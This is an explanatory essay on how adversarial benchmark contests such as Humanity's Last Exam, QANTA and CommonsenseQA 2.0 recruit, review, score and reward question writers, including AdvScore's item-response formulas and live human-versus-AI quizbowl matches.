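The 19% is a share of attempts, and a writer who revised the same question ten times could account for ten of them, so the share of distinct questions that eventually beat the models may have been much higher. Phan and colleagues elsewhere call the same 70,000 attempts "submissions", which makes it sound as if that many finished questions came in. The organisers put some of the candidates in a private set, so the last row does not mean that they rejected 3,500.

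All the human reviewers had a graduate degree in their field, such as a master's, a PhD or a law degree. Scale AI found them through Outlier, its platform for expert contractors, and trained them. They chose submissions in their areas and gave the writers feedback. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round.

First-round reviewers scored questions from 0 to 5, giving 0 to spam, unoriginal questions and anything outside the scope of the exam. Other low scores meant a question needed revision, and the highest scores went to graduate-level or otherwise excellent questions. Reviewers could also choose "Unsure", for instance if a submitter looked suspicious. In the second round, organisers and selected reviewers used a different rubric to choose the final questions. One of its categories covered easy questions that the models had got wrong, including questions that were hard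 only because they needed a long calculation.

Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to check a solution in full if this would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is enough to recognise spam but often not enough to notice an expert's mistake, and some wrong answers did get through. The limit is understandable given the workload, since one to three five-minute reviews of each of 13,000 questions would take roughly 1,100 to 3,250 hours. Without the model check, the first round could have taken up to five times as long, because there were 70,000 attempts, though many were presumably drafts of the same questions.

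The second round produced 2,700 public questions and a private set. The organisers removed questions with errors or easily searchable answers, replaced some of them from a reserve pool, and settled on 2,500 in April 2025. They also kept accepting questions after the prize deadline.

### Who could win a prize

The Center for AI Safety required entrants to be over 18. The contest's organisers could not win prizes, nor could employees or current contractors of Scale AI, which provided the prize money. Staff of the two organisations judged the entries, and their decisions were final. The ban on contractors presumably covered the Outlier reviewers, who could otherwise have won prizes in a contest they were helping to judge.

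The organisers could not give awards to teams under sanctions or on US terrorist lists. Winners in other countries had to make sure they could legally accept the money, and all winners had to pay their own taxes. These conditions apply to the prizes, not to who could become a co-author without winning one.

Entrants also had to declare that an entry was their own original work, that they owned any copyright in it, and that it revealed nobody else's confidential information. The last condition matters because unpublished research is a good source of questions that no model has been trained on. A scientist at a company could use her own unpublished result only if her employer had no claim to it or gave permission.

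### QANTA's rules and the Kaggle contest

QANTA's entry rules changed between contests, though not steadily in one direction:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A separate form for each part of the contest | Form for writers | Sign-up form and single account |
| Amount | No stated minimum or maximum | Sets of ten, up to six sets | No stated minimum or maximum |
| Originality | Not previously published | Not previously shared or submitted elsewhere | Not previously published |
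| Ways to submit | Web interface or spreadsheet | Web interface or Google Doc | Web interface preferred, Google Presentation accepted |
| Selection | Editorial review | Editors accept or correct usable questions | Payment for accepted questions only |

The 2024 rules did the most to limit the number of submissions. QANTA also limited each author to three prizes for sets, which left little financial reason to submit all six sets. In 2026 it has no minimum batch size and pays a few dollars for each accepted question. This suits a writer with one or two good ideas, but it also makes it easier to submit a weak question in the hope that it will be accepted.

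QANTA's web interface tests questions against AI systems, but writers could submit by other routes in all three years. In 2024 QANTA strongly encouraged writers who used a Google Doc to check, in the interface or some other way, that their questions were hard for AI. An editor could therefore receive a well-written question that every model answers immediately. Humanity's Last Exam tested questions against models before human review, so reviewers should not have had to spend time on such questions.

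QANTA also has rules that would make little sense for an academic exam. In 2026, questions must follow the mix of subjects used by PACE, an American quizbowl organisation, and any images must be legal to use. The subject rule prevents writers from submitting too many questions on whatever topic stumps the current models. It also means that a writer with many good questions on one subject may have to write about another.

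The prizes in the Kaggle contest for Humanity's First Exam are Kaggle merchandise. In its launch announcement, Google did not mention team sizes, submission limits, the use of AI or how it would judge the entries. These choices matter more here than they did for Humanity's Last Exam. Almost anyone can write an everyday question, so requiring expertise will not limit the number of entries. The automatic check is also weaker when the best models fail a few per cent of the time by chance. But everyday questions are quicker to review, since anyone can count the letters on a neon sign in seconds, while a question about a hummingbird's tail muscles needs an anatomist.

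### Questions written by AI

Neither the Center for AI Safety's terms nor QANTA's rules for 2023, 2024 and 2026 mention questions written by AI. A ban on published questions does not cover them, because a newly generated question is unpublished. The requirement of "original work" for Humanity's Last Exam comes closer to covering them, but it is unclear how it applies to someone who picks one of several drafts by a model and rewrites half of it.

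AI drafting weakens safeguards that rely on entries taking effort to write. Ten questions of 600 characters each are a lot of work for a person, but a language model can produce them in minutes. A model can also write the detailed explanation required for Humanity's Last Exam and make it look plausible to a reviewer who has only five minutes. An entrant can also test thousands of drafts on the target models and submit only those that the models get wrong. These entries may all pass the automatic check, leaving human reviewers to do all the filtering.

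In 2025, models were not very good at writing questions that stumped other models, but newer ones may do better, particularly if a person chooses among their drafts.

A complete ban on using AI to write questions would be hard to enforce and may not be desirable. A sound question that people can answer and the model cannot shows the same weakness whoever wrote it. But authorship matters if organisers want to measure how hard it is for people to stump a model, because a writer with an AI assistant can make far more attempts. Asking entrants how they used AI would let organisers count AI-assisted entries separately, although some would not answer truthfully.

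### Open calls and invited experts

The best argument for an open call is the range of people it reaches. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed to Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* includes a question about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another that requires translating an inscription in Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone. A small team of invited writers would be unlikely to write both.

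An open call can produce an uneven mix of subjects because it depends on who chooses to enter. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. That imbalance is partly deliberate, because the organisers emphasised mathematics. Organisers who invite writers can correct an imbalance by recruiting more historians, for example. QANTA is an open contest but gets a more even spread by fixing the mix of subjects in advance.

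Open calls also bring in ideas that the organisers did not expect and may not want. The economist's son suggested asking the models for hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of 3, for example, is 1¹ × 2² × 3³ = 108. According to *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, some fairly low numbers stumped all the models, but the reviewers rejected the question as too simple. That was reasonable for an exam that excluded straightforward calculations and questions that ordinary people could easily answer, but it meant the exam left out a weakness shared by every model tested. Google is now asking the public for simple questions that models get wrong, and the hyperfactorial question would arguably qualify.

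Questions from invited experts need less filtering. In the spring 2023 contest, 46% of the trivia writers' questions survived editing and the players' objections. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam put 2,500 of about 13,000 submissions (19%) in the public exam, even though all 13,000 had already passed the model check. This comparison is unfair to the open call, since some good questions went into the private set and the organisers were choosing the best questions rather than keeping every acceptable one. However, organisers have to find the writers they invite, and they tend to find people they already know.

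Choosing between the two approaches would be easier if organisers published figures on spam. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues give the number of questions at each stage, but not how many of the rejected ones were spam, copies or honest questions that fell short. Even a count of first-round zeros would not show how many were spam, because reviewers gave zero to both spam and serious questions outside the exam's scope. QANTA gives no figures on spam in its contest rules for 2023, 2024 or 2026, and Google's contest is still running.

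## How questions are scored and writers are paid

Organisers need a way to award points or money for questions that the AI gets wrong and suitable people get right. A computer can check in seconds whether the AI failed, but suitable people have to try the question to check whether they can answer it. If organisers reward writers whenever the AI fails, writers can earn the reward most easily by writing bad questions.

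*longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which contest software counted nonsense as fooling the model. The team showed a reading system a paragraph about the BBC's revival of a *Hitchhiker's Guide* computer game, then typed in a garbled string of words about Tweedledum and Tweedledee that was not an English question. The system answered "the Tertiary Phase", the answer on record was "September 2004", and the software displayed "You fooled the model!" The team was testing how the system behaved, but a writer paid each time the model was fooled could have earned money the same way.

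### Why human answers have to count

Suppose an organiser offers a dollar per question. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that one skilled person and one model answer independently.

| Question | Person right | Model right | Average pay if the model must fail | Average pay if the person must also succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 0% | 0% | $1.00 | $0.00 |
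| Very obscure fact | 10% | 5% | $0.95 | $0.10 |
| Good stumping question | 90% | 30% | $0.70 | $0.63 |
| Easy question | 99% | 97% | $0.03 | $0.03 |

Under the first rule, nonsense earns the most, and the good question earns less than the obscure one. Under the second rule, the good question earns over six times as much as the obscure one.

Under the second rule, a writer usually earns nothing for a question with a wrong answer key, because people who know the right answer also fail to match the key. The exception is when the writer and the human players share the same mistake. If they all believe that the heart was the first organ transplanted, the players will match the key and a model that correctly answers "kidney" will be marked wrong. Organisers therefore need editors even if they pay for human success.

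### Points for beating an AI or another player

*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) turned question writing into a game for paid online workers. A player writes a yes/no question or a claim, such as "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese", sees the AI's answer, and marks that answer right or wrong. Other players then check the question. The game suggests a topic and a linking phrase (in this example, "playing card" and "is capable of") and gives extra points for using them.

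| Event | Points for the writer |
|---|---|
| The AI is wrong | +5 |
| The AI is wrong and the question uses the linking phrase | +4 more |
| The AI is wrong and the question uses the topic | +4 more |
| The AI is right | +3 |
| The question fails the quality check | −3 |
| The final answer differs from the writer's | −2 |

Players received $4.40 for 300 points, so the best possible question earned about 19 cents and a question the AI answered correctly earned about 4 cents.

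The penalties look too small. Without the suggested phrases, a player who falsely marks a correct AI answer as wrong gains 5 points and loses 2 when the checkers disagree, which leaves her with the same 3 points she would have got for being honest. With both phrases, she gains 13, loses 2 and keeps 11. A writer can keep 10 points even for a question that the checkers throw out, if she loses only the deduction. Talmor and colleagues also protected the dataset by dropping workers who had 30% or more of their questions discarded or who did badly as checkers. They kept 14,343 of 144,682 questions.

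Small penalties still changed what people wrote. After Talmor and colleagues introduced the 3-point deduction and began notifying players daily about rejected questions, checkers' agreement with the writers' answers rose by 4.8 percentage points. But the questions also became easier for AI. Unicorn, the best model they tested, improved from 66% to almost 70% accuracy, apparently because players avoided questions that might be too hard for the checkers. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed.

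Writers can also exploit the same weakness repeatedly. Talmor and colleagues retrained the AI five times on the questions they had collected, so a trick that worked in the first week might not work later. Another loophole was to look up an obscure fact on the web, such as "Lobsters taste with their feet", and ask whether it was true. The researchers searched Google for every question and removed 421 that closely matched a search result.

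*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) describes the game that produced the FM2 claims. Google employees wrote true or false claims based on Wikipedia pages. Another player, the voter, then saw two claims and had to pick the false one. Up to 120 points were available, and this number fell over time and with each piece of evidence the voter requested. If the voter chose correctly, the voter got the remaining points and the author got the points the voter had lost. If the voter chose wrongly, neither got anything.

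Each point is worth one second, and in one example, asking for a piece of evidence uses up 30 seconds. A voter who takes 40 seconds and asks for one piece would therefore keep 50 of the 120 points, and the author would get the other 70. Authors do best with claims that voters nearly get wrong. They also earn points when voters like their claims, which gives them a reason to avoid dull ones.

Eisenschlos and colleagues looked for claims that were too hard by estimating each claim's success rate. They added five imaginary votes to each claim, four correct and one incorrect, so that a single wrong vote could not make it look faulty. Twenty-five claims had an estimate below 50%. On inspection, only three of these were incorrect, and the rest were hard but sound.

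The game gave writers points for claims that other players found difficult, not for defeating an AI. Writers could see which evidence a simple search system would retrieve for their claim. Eisenschlos and colleagues expected that claims that were difficult for players would also be difficult for computers, which was a reasonable guess in 2021.

### Validation as a hurdle

In 2022 the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (having people write questions against a live model) held a contest. It ranked teams by their *validated model error rate*, the share of questions that experts confirmed had fooled the model. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), another team's account, describes one track for writing questions, one for producing 10,000 training examples and one for building better models. In the writing track, each team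 submitted 100 questions about short passages that the organisers supplied.

Because the number of questions was fixed, a team could not win by submitting thousands of weak ones. Kovatchev and colleagues' team was in first place with an error rate of 62%, though the experts had not yet validated the results. One of its questions asked where the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show, was staged on 13 June 1935. The passage says the show moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on 13 June 1936. The model answered "Dixie Tabernacle", apparently because it matched "June 13".

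This kind of error rate depends on which passages the writers choose. The team sometimes skipped passages that were too simple or did not suit its tactics, and wrote several questions about promising ones, so the model would probably have failed less often if the passages had been chosen at random.

Validation also treats questions that people find easy the same as ones they can barely answer. Kovatchev and colleagues deliberately used sentences that are hard to process, such as "Who is the director of the movie directing?" They expected people to understand these questions given enough time, but did not test this. A contest that paid writers according to how often or how quickly people answered correctly would have given the team less reason to use such sentences.

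Writers for GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, instead earned bonuses when experts answered correctly and when skilled non-experts did not. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the set as a test, reports that experts in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions where they later recognised a mistake. Non-experts got 34%, even though they could use the web and spent more than half an hour on average. Guessing would give 25%.

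GPQA's best-known subset, Diamond, contains 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Requiring two experts to answer correctly is a much better safeguard than requiring one. With four options, one person guessing will match the key 25% of the time, but two people guessing independently will both match it only about 6% of the time. An ambiguous question with two defensible options would still pass this check about a quarter of the time if each expert chose between them at random.

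GPQA pays bonuses for questions that need expertise, but an AI model may still answer them correctly because its training data can include the textbooks that experts read. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the set came out, and later models have done much better.

### Large prizes and a place on the paper

Humanity's Last Exam offered far more money, with a $500,000 prize pool that provided $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500 (Phan et al.). Half the money went to the top 50 questions. About 13,000 submissions stumped the models, so only about 4% of them could win a prize, and the prize money averaged about $38 across all 13,000.

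Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Since there were only 550 prizes and the public exam has 2,500 questions, most accepted questions earned only co-authorship. Cesare Ardito, a mathematician who contributed to the exam, lists both the prizes and co-authorship among his reasons for taking part. Co-authorship has become more valuable since *Nature* published the paper. Queen Mary University of London celebrated both the prize and the publication in *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners of "Humanity's Last Exam" Competition* (2026). A writer got the same credit for one accepted question as for twenty, so co-authorship encouraged writers to get one question accepted but gave them little reason to write more.

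None of these rewards depended on whether another person could answer the question. Fast Company Middle East's *Will 'Humanity's Last Exam' be able to stump expert-level AI?* reported that the call asked for questions that are hard for non-experts. The organisers relied on their reviewers to judge this and picked the prizewinners themselves. Few other people may be able to attempt a question about someone's unpublished research, but a contest with $5,000 prizes could probably have afforded to pay a second expert to try the top candidate questions without seeing the answers.

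### QANTA's changing rewards

QANTA has tried several ways of paying writers. In 2023, it gave up to 25 points for each of four criteria: how well the questions separated strong players from weak ones, how much better humans did than AI, how varied the questions were, and how many passed editorial review. Only the second directly measures whether people beat AI, so a writer whose questions were varied and well made but easy for AI could still score well on the other three.

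The two accounts of the 2023 prizes differ on third place. QANTA's page lists $500, $250 and $150 for the top three writers, while Sung and colleagues report a third prize of $100 and say they ranked the writers' question sets by AdvScore. They also report a total of $1,100 in gift cards for the trivia experts. The three prizes on QANTA's page plus its $200 for the best human team add up to $1,100, so $150 is probably right.

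In 2024, QANTA offered $50 for a set of ten questions that beat the ones written by its own staff. It also offered $50 for each of the five best questions if more than five authors submitted qualifying sets. A comparison with staff questions remains useful as models improve, because a new model that makes every question easier affects both sets.

For 2026, QANTA's *Prizes and Awards* offers $5 for every accepted question. It also offers two $50 prizes, one for the best question by quality and one for the question that best defeats AI, and two $100 prizes for the best packets (sets of questions) on the same criteria. The $5 payment makes writers' earnings depend less on winning. A writer with ten accepted questions earns $50, the amount of a question prize, even without winning one.

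With separate prizes for elegance and for defeating AI, judges don't have to weigh one against the other. But separate prizes also give writers two different goals, and a question written only to defeat AI can win that prize as long as it is good enough for the editors to accept. QANTA also pays the top three teams of human players $250, $150 and $50. These payments matter because a question can't show that people are better than AI if the players have no reason to try.

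### Telling a hard question from an ambiguous one

Even when contests collect human answers, the percentage who get a question right can mislead, because a sound question and a flawed one can have the same percentage. For example, eight players might try the ambiguous question "What is a capital of Georgia?" and another example from Sung and colleagues, "Who founded Tbilisi?", with four getting each one right. If the four best players knew who founded Tbilisi and the four weakest did not, that question is hard but sound. If the players who matched the answer key on the Georgia question ranked first, third, sixth and last, success on it had little to do with skill.

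*Item response theory*, a statistical model from educational testing, uses this pattern. It estimates how skilled each answerer is and how difficult each question is from who answered what correctly. In the version Sung and colleagues use, the probability of a right answer is

p = σ(γ(β − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here β is the answerer's skill and θ is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. If they are equal, the answerer has a 50% chance of being right. The question's *discriminability*, γ, determines how much skill affects that chance. With γ = 1, an answerer whose skill is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and one whose skill is one unit below it has a 27% chance. With γ = 3, these become 95% and 5%. With γ = 0, everyone has a 50% chance.

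The Tbilisi question would get a high γ and the Georgia question a γ near zero, even though half the players got each one right. These numbers aren't known in advance, so a computer starts with random values for every player and question and adjusts them all together until they fit the recorded answers well. It also pulls the values slightly towards the average, so that a few odd answers don't produce extreme estimates.

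This works only if some people get the question right. If everyone fails, the model gives it a high difficulty, whether the answer is obscure or the answer key is wrong. Sung and colleagues mention a version of the theory with an extra number that represents whether a question is answerable, but leave it for future work.

### Building AdvScore

To calculate AdvScore, Sung and colleagues combine the human–model margin with two adjustments.

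For the margin, they take the people whose skill is above the human average and use the mean skill of that group, β_H. They do the same for the models to get β_M. The margin for a question is then

μ = σ(γ(β_H − θ)) − σ(γ(β_M − θ))

The first adjustment reduces the margin when experts disagree. The experts are either a hand-picked panel or people at least one standard deviation above the human average. The fitted model estimates each expert's probability of answering correctly. The disagreement, δ, is the average distance between these probabilities and their mean, and the adjustment divides the margin by 1 + δ.

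The second adjustment is a bonus for questions that tell us a lot about skill. At a given skill level, a question provides γ²p(1 − p) of what statisticians call *information*. This is largest where the outcome is most uncertain, since an answer tells us little if everyone at that level gets the question right. The total information is the area under this curve. There is a shortcut for finding it: the slope of p is γp(1 − p), so the area is γ times the total rise in p from 0 to 1, which is just γ. The bonus is therefore

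κ = 1 − e^(−γ)

and the complete score is

AdvScore = μ/(1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Suppose the skilled humans have β = 1, the skilled models have β = 0, and a question has θ = 0.5, γ = 1 and δ = 0.05. The humans' chance of answering correctly is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622 and the models' is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.378, so μ ≈ 0.245. The bonus is κ = 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.632. The score is 0.245/1.05 × 1.632 ≈ 0.38.

If we change only the difficulty, to θ = 3, the humans' chance of answering correctly falls to 12% and the models' to 5%, and the score drops to about 0.11. AdvScore discourages obscure questions in this way. But an easy question with θ = −2, which the humans get right 95% of the time and the models 88%, also scores about 0.11, so organisers who want questions that people can usually answer would have to set a separate minimum for human success.

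Discriminability counts twice, because a higher γ raises both the margin and the bonus. With the original difficulty and γ = 3, the score would be about 1.18. The highest possible score is 2, so AdvScore can't be read as a percentage.

### Four question sets compared

Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to four question sets. AdvQA is their own set from the spring 2023 contest, TrickMe contains the 2018 quizbowl questions, and FM2 comes from *Fool Me Twice*. Bamboogle is a 2022 set of general-knowledge questions that combine two facts, such as the capital of the second-largest US state by area. The values are averages over the questions in each set.

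| Set | AdvScore | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | Bonus κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

The text of the paper gives TrickMe's margin as 0.13, but that is its AdvScore, and a margin of 0.09 fits the formula.

AdvQA does best, mainly because it has the largest margin between people and models. Skilled people were on average 17 percentage points more likely than skilled models to answer its questions correctly. Bamboogle separates strong answerers from weak ones just as well, but the strong answerers tend to be models. FM2's small negative margin is unsurprising because its writers earned points for writing items that people found difficult.

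However, different people answered each set. Online workers and eight teams of trivia experts answered AdvQA's questions, while Sung and colleagues collected the human answers for Bamboogle from 165 online workers. A team of trivia experts would probably know the capital of Texas more reliably than online workers would, so some of the difference between 0.31 and −0.21 may come from who was answering. The comparison would be fairer if one group had tried all four sets.

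### Where AdvScore can mislead

AdvQA had a small expert panel, whose tournaments produced 780 human answers, or at most about four for each of the 182 final questions. Sung and colleagues print the raw human success rates for four of these questions, and all are one third or two thirds, which is consistent with three answers each. If experts have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 35% chance that at most one of three will get it right. Item response theory helps by using the same players' answers to other questions, but it can't remove that much randomness. For three questions that the most skilled team answered correctly, it put the team's chance of doing so at only 55% to 57% each.

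The score also depends on which models the organisers include. Suppose three models have skills of 0, 1 and 2. Their average is 1, so only the best one counts as skilled, and β_M = 2. Adding two poor models with skills of −2 lowers the average to −0.2, so all three original models count as skilled and β_M drops to 1. The margin grows although no model has become worse. Sung and colleagues included models from 2020 to 2024, some of them much weaker than GPT-4. When they added newer models year by year, the scores tended to fall.

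The discount for expert disagreement has a limited effect on scores. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their average distance from the mean can't exceed 0.5, and the discount can't exceed one third. In practice it is much smaller. Sung and colleagues attribute the low score of a question about the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave* to disagreement, because the sky has several hues. But the question's δ is 0.106, which lowers its score by less than 10%.

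The discount can also penalize the wrong questions, because it uses the probabilities that the fitted model predicts for the experts. For an ambiguous question with γ near zero, the model predicts about 50% for every expert, so they seem to agree perfectly and the question gets no discount. Its score is still low because its margin is close to zero. A sound question with θ = 1.5 and γ = 3 gives two experts with skills of 1 and 2 predicted chances of 18% and 82%, and it loses about a quarter of its score because it separates them so well.

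More seriously, the formula can hide cases where people did better than models on a particular question. β_H and β_M are the same for every question in a set, and Sung and colleagues chose settings that keep γ above zero. If the skilled models have the higher overall skill, the margin is therefore negative for every question, regardless of how people and models did on it. A Bamboogle question about the founding date of the university where researchers discovered plutonium has an AdvScore of −0.365, even though people got it right 45% of the time and models 17%.

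Sung and colleagues take this as evidence that raw success rates are not enough. It seems at least as likely that people really were better at this question and that a model with a single skill number for each answerer could not represent this. Their results mostly fit this explanation, since every AdvQA question has a positive score. However, one FM2 claim in an appendix has a small positive margin in a set with a negative average. The formula should not allow this, so they may have calculated that example differently.

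This matters for paying writers, because a question on a narrow subject where people beat otherwise superior models could get a lower AdvScore, even though it is exactly what organisers want. They could reduce the problem by estimating skill separately for each subject, or by checking the raw success rates of any question whose score looks odd.

AdvScore also does not account for a model's confidence, as Sung and colleagues acknowledge. A model that is 95% sure of a wrong answer gets the same mark as one that is 20% sure, although the first is much more likely to mislead a user.

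Writers also can't see their AdvScore while they work, because it depends on answers from people who haven't played yet. In 2023, they could win a prize for questions that favoured skilled humans over models, but the editor could only show them whether a few computer systems had failed to answer correctly.

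## Live matches between people and AI systems

QANTA's organisers now collect most of their human answers at live tournaments, where quiz players compete against AI systems or alongside them.

### Who should play?

The choice of human players can change the result. Most people recruited online would probably fail a question about rhythms in Clara Schumann's works, so an AI system that also failed would look no worse. Pianists might all answer correctly, and the same AI error would count as evidence of a human advantage.

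Online workers are cheap and easy to recruit in large numbers, but they may know little about the subject and have little reason to try hard. Subject specialists suit a test like GPQA, but organisers need a different panel for every field. Quiz experts answer hard questions for fun. They know something about most subjects and far more than most people, though usually less than a specialist on any one topic. QANTA's *Human Teams*, the 2026 call for players, invited tournament quizbowl players and trivia enthusiasts.

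For *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) asked fifteen players to work through 35 to 40 questions clue by clue, outside any match. This was tedious, and one player called it "remarkably hard", so the researchers collected most of their human data at three fast-paced competitions with 17 teams of trivia players. In 55 of the 93 matches, people played against one of three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 or the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct. The 243 questions were pyramidal, and their writers used editing software that showed GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence.

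The strongest quarter of the teams answered correctly at a rate that peaked at more than twice the best model's. But for most of each question, GPT-4 trailed only about half the human teams, so it might have beaten a panel of weaker teams. Sung and colleagues ranked the teams by their correct answers in these matches, so luck probably makes the top quarter look a little better than it was.

### How a QANTA 2026 match works

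Under QANTA's *Human Rules*, each team has up to three people and at least one AI system. Before each round, team captains pick two AI systems each, in order from the worst record to the best. The same system can't play on both sides of a match.

A match alternates between two kinds of questions. A *tossup* is a pyramidal question that the moderator reads aloud and any player, human or AI, can interrupt by buzzing. The first team to buzz gets 10 points for a right answer. If it is wrong, it loses 5 points and is locked out of the question. The other team then hears the remaining clues and can answer once, for 10 points if right and no penalty if wrong.

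Teammates can't discuss answers during a tossup. People hear other players' wrong answers, while AI systems learn only that somebody was wrong, so people can rule out an answer that the AI might repeat. The 2026 tossups also contain images. According to QANTA's *Rules Overview*, people see an image while the moderator reads its accompanying text, but AI systems receive the image only after the moderator finishes reading. QANTA delays the image for AI systems to allow for human reaction time.

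Teams choose whether and how their AI systems buzz. By default, a system buzzes on its own. A team can instead see the system's confidence as the moderator reads and buzz on its behalf, or mute it so it cannot buzz. Teams can change this setting at halftime and can also mute a system once during the game.

The team that wins a tossup gets a *bonus*, a three-part question on one theme. For each part, the players have two seconds to write down their own answers. They then agree on one answer and decide whether to look at their AI systems' suggestions.

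| What the team does | Points for each part |
|---|---|
| Answers without looking at the AI suggestions | 10 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Looks, then answers | 5 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Looks, then declines to answer | 1 if neither the people nor the AI had the right answer, otherwise 0 |

Ignoring the single point for declining, a team should look at the AI systems' suggestions only if they would more than double its chance of being right. At the 2025 tournaments, where looking carried no penalty, people were right 42.6% of the time before seeing the suggestions and 81.4% afterwards. Under the 2026 scoring, those rates would earn about 4.3 points per part without looking and 4.1 with looking. A team that always looked would gain almost nothing from its AI systems, so players have to judge which answers they are unsure about.

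### When to buzz

Suppose a player has an answer that is right with probability p. Buzzing first earns, on average,

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

points. This is positive when p is above 1/3, which is also the rough figure in QANTA's rules.

However, a wrong answer also gives the other team a free attempt. If the opponents would then be right with probability q, and we count their 10 points as our loss, the average value of buzzing becomes

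10p − (1 − p)(5 + 10q)

and the break-even probability is (5 + 10q)/(15 + 10q). With q = 1/2, it is 1/2. Against opponents who would certainly get the answer, it rises to 3/5.

These thresholds assume that staying silent is worth nothing, which is rarely true. With q = 1/2, buzzing is worth 20p − 10 points. If an easy clue is probably coming and the opponents are slow, waiting might be worth 4 points, so the player should wait until she is 70% sure. If the opponents are about to buzz, waiting might be worth −4 points, so she should buzz once she is 30% sure. If winning a tossup also brings either team an average of 10 bonus points, the break-even probability with q = 1/2 falls from 50% to about 43%, because the 5-point penalty is smaller relative to the points at stake.

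A good buzzer therefore needs *calibration*, a match between how confident it is and how often it is right. Suppose two AI systems have the same knowledge and both buzz when they put their chances at 50%. If one is right half the time in these cases, it breaks even, while if the other is right only a quarter of the time, its team loses an average of 5 points per buzz, counting the opponents' gains. An underconfident system also loses points, because it waits while somebody else answers. Calibration stops mattering once the opponents have been locked out, because the team can then listen to the end and guess without penalty, so answers given at that stage test only knowledge.

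In one GRACE match, GPT-4o interrupted a question early with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points. The human team waited for more clues and correctly answered "Van Gogh self-portraits". Sung and colleagues found more generally that the models were more confident than people when wrong and relatively underconfident when right. Overall, people were less accurate than the models but better calibrated.

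To score this, the researchers multiply a model's confidence after each clue by +1 if its guess is right and by −1 if it is wrong. They then weight the result by 1 − h, where h is the share of human buzzes so far that were correct, and average over the clues. A confident mistake lowers the score most when people don't yet know the answer, because they are then least able to notice it. But the weight can be erratic early in a question. If only one team has buzzed and it was right, h is 1, and the model's guess doesn't affect the score even though the other teams don't yet know the answer.

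### Where people and models differ

Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, extended item response theory to give each answerer five skills instead of the single one behind AdvScore. The probability of a right answer is

p = σ(r₁(s₁ − d₁) + … + r₅(s₅ − d₅))

where each s is one of the answerer's skills, d is the question's difficulty on that skill, and the weights r add up to 1. A question about thermodynamics would put most of its weight on science, so a player's skill at history would hardly affect the prediction.

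The researchers fitted this model to more than 300,000 responses from 155 quizbowl players and about 70 AI systems. They derived the five skills from the data and named them afterwards. People did best on what the researchers called *abductive recall*, where a question describes something indirectly, without the names that would identify it, such as a story told without naming its characters. Large language models often beat people on history and events. One such question asks who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular castle (Richard the Lionheart). The clue is complicated but clearly specifies what is missing.

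The human advantage came partly from pooling answers. Most players had tried only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues combined players of similar skill into groups of up to 15 and usually took the majority answer. GPT-4 Turbo matched individual people on complex abductive questions. The questions had also been online since 2011, so the models may have seen them before.

Other results mostly show models gaining on people. In 2019, people still had a slight edge over QANTA's system, but according to Carroll, such systems now outperform even highly skilled players on many measures of raw accuracy. Sung and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered 80% of the 2018 contest's questions correctly after only 60% of the clues. It is harder to say whether people are still ahead on abductive recall, because researchers have to refit the five-skill model whenever they add a new AI system.

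### The 2025 tournaments

In June 2025, QANTA held one tournament in person and one online. According to *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 games with 16 AI systems as teammates. Both sides in every game included people and AI, so the final standings don't show whether the people or the AI systems played better. The bonus questions are more informative, because every team had to answer before seeing the AI suggestions and again afterwards.

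| Who answered | Bonus parts right |
|---|---|
| The people, before seeing AI suggestions | 42.6% |
| One of their two AI systems, chosen at random | 59.2% |
| Whichever of the two AI systems was right, if either was | 77.5% |
| The people, after seeing both suggestions | 81.4% |

The AI systems were clearly more accurate than the people, even though the writers had tried to exploit AI weaknesses. People led by more than 20 percentage points on only 11% of the bonus questions, while AI led by that much on 45%. This comparison is a little unfair to the writers, who wanted bonuses that neither side could answer easily alone, but few of these questions showed people doing something the AI could not.

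People remained better at deciding when to answer. On tossups, 20.0% of human buzzes were wrong, compared with 29.4% of AI buzzes. In one game, an AI system buzzed after a few words about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the system.

Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, compared with an estimate of what they would have scored with their AI systems active throughout. These gains are approximate because the researchers could not know whether a person would have answered correctly after an AI's early mistake. Teams made 73% of their mutings after the best moment, often when the system had already lost them points. They muted more on music and spatial reasoning, but generally let the AI play on literature and military history. Their choice on military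 history fits Gor and colleagues' finding that large models are strong on history.

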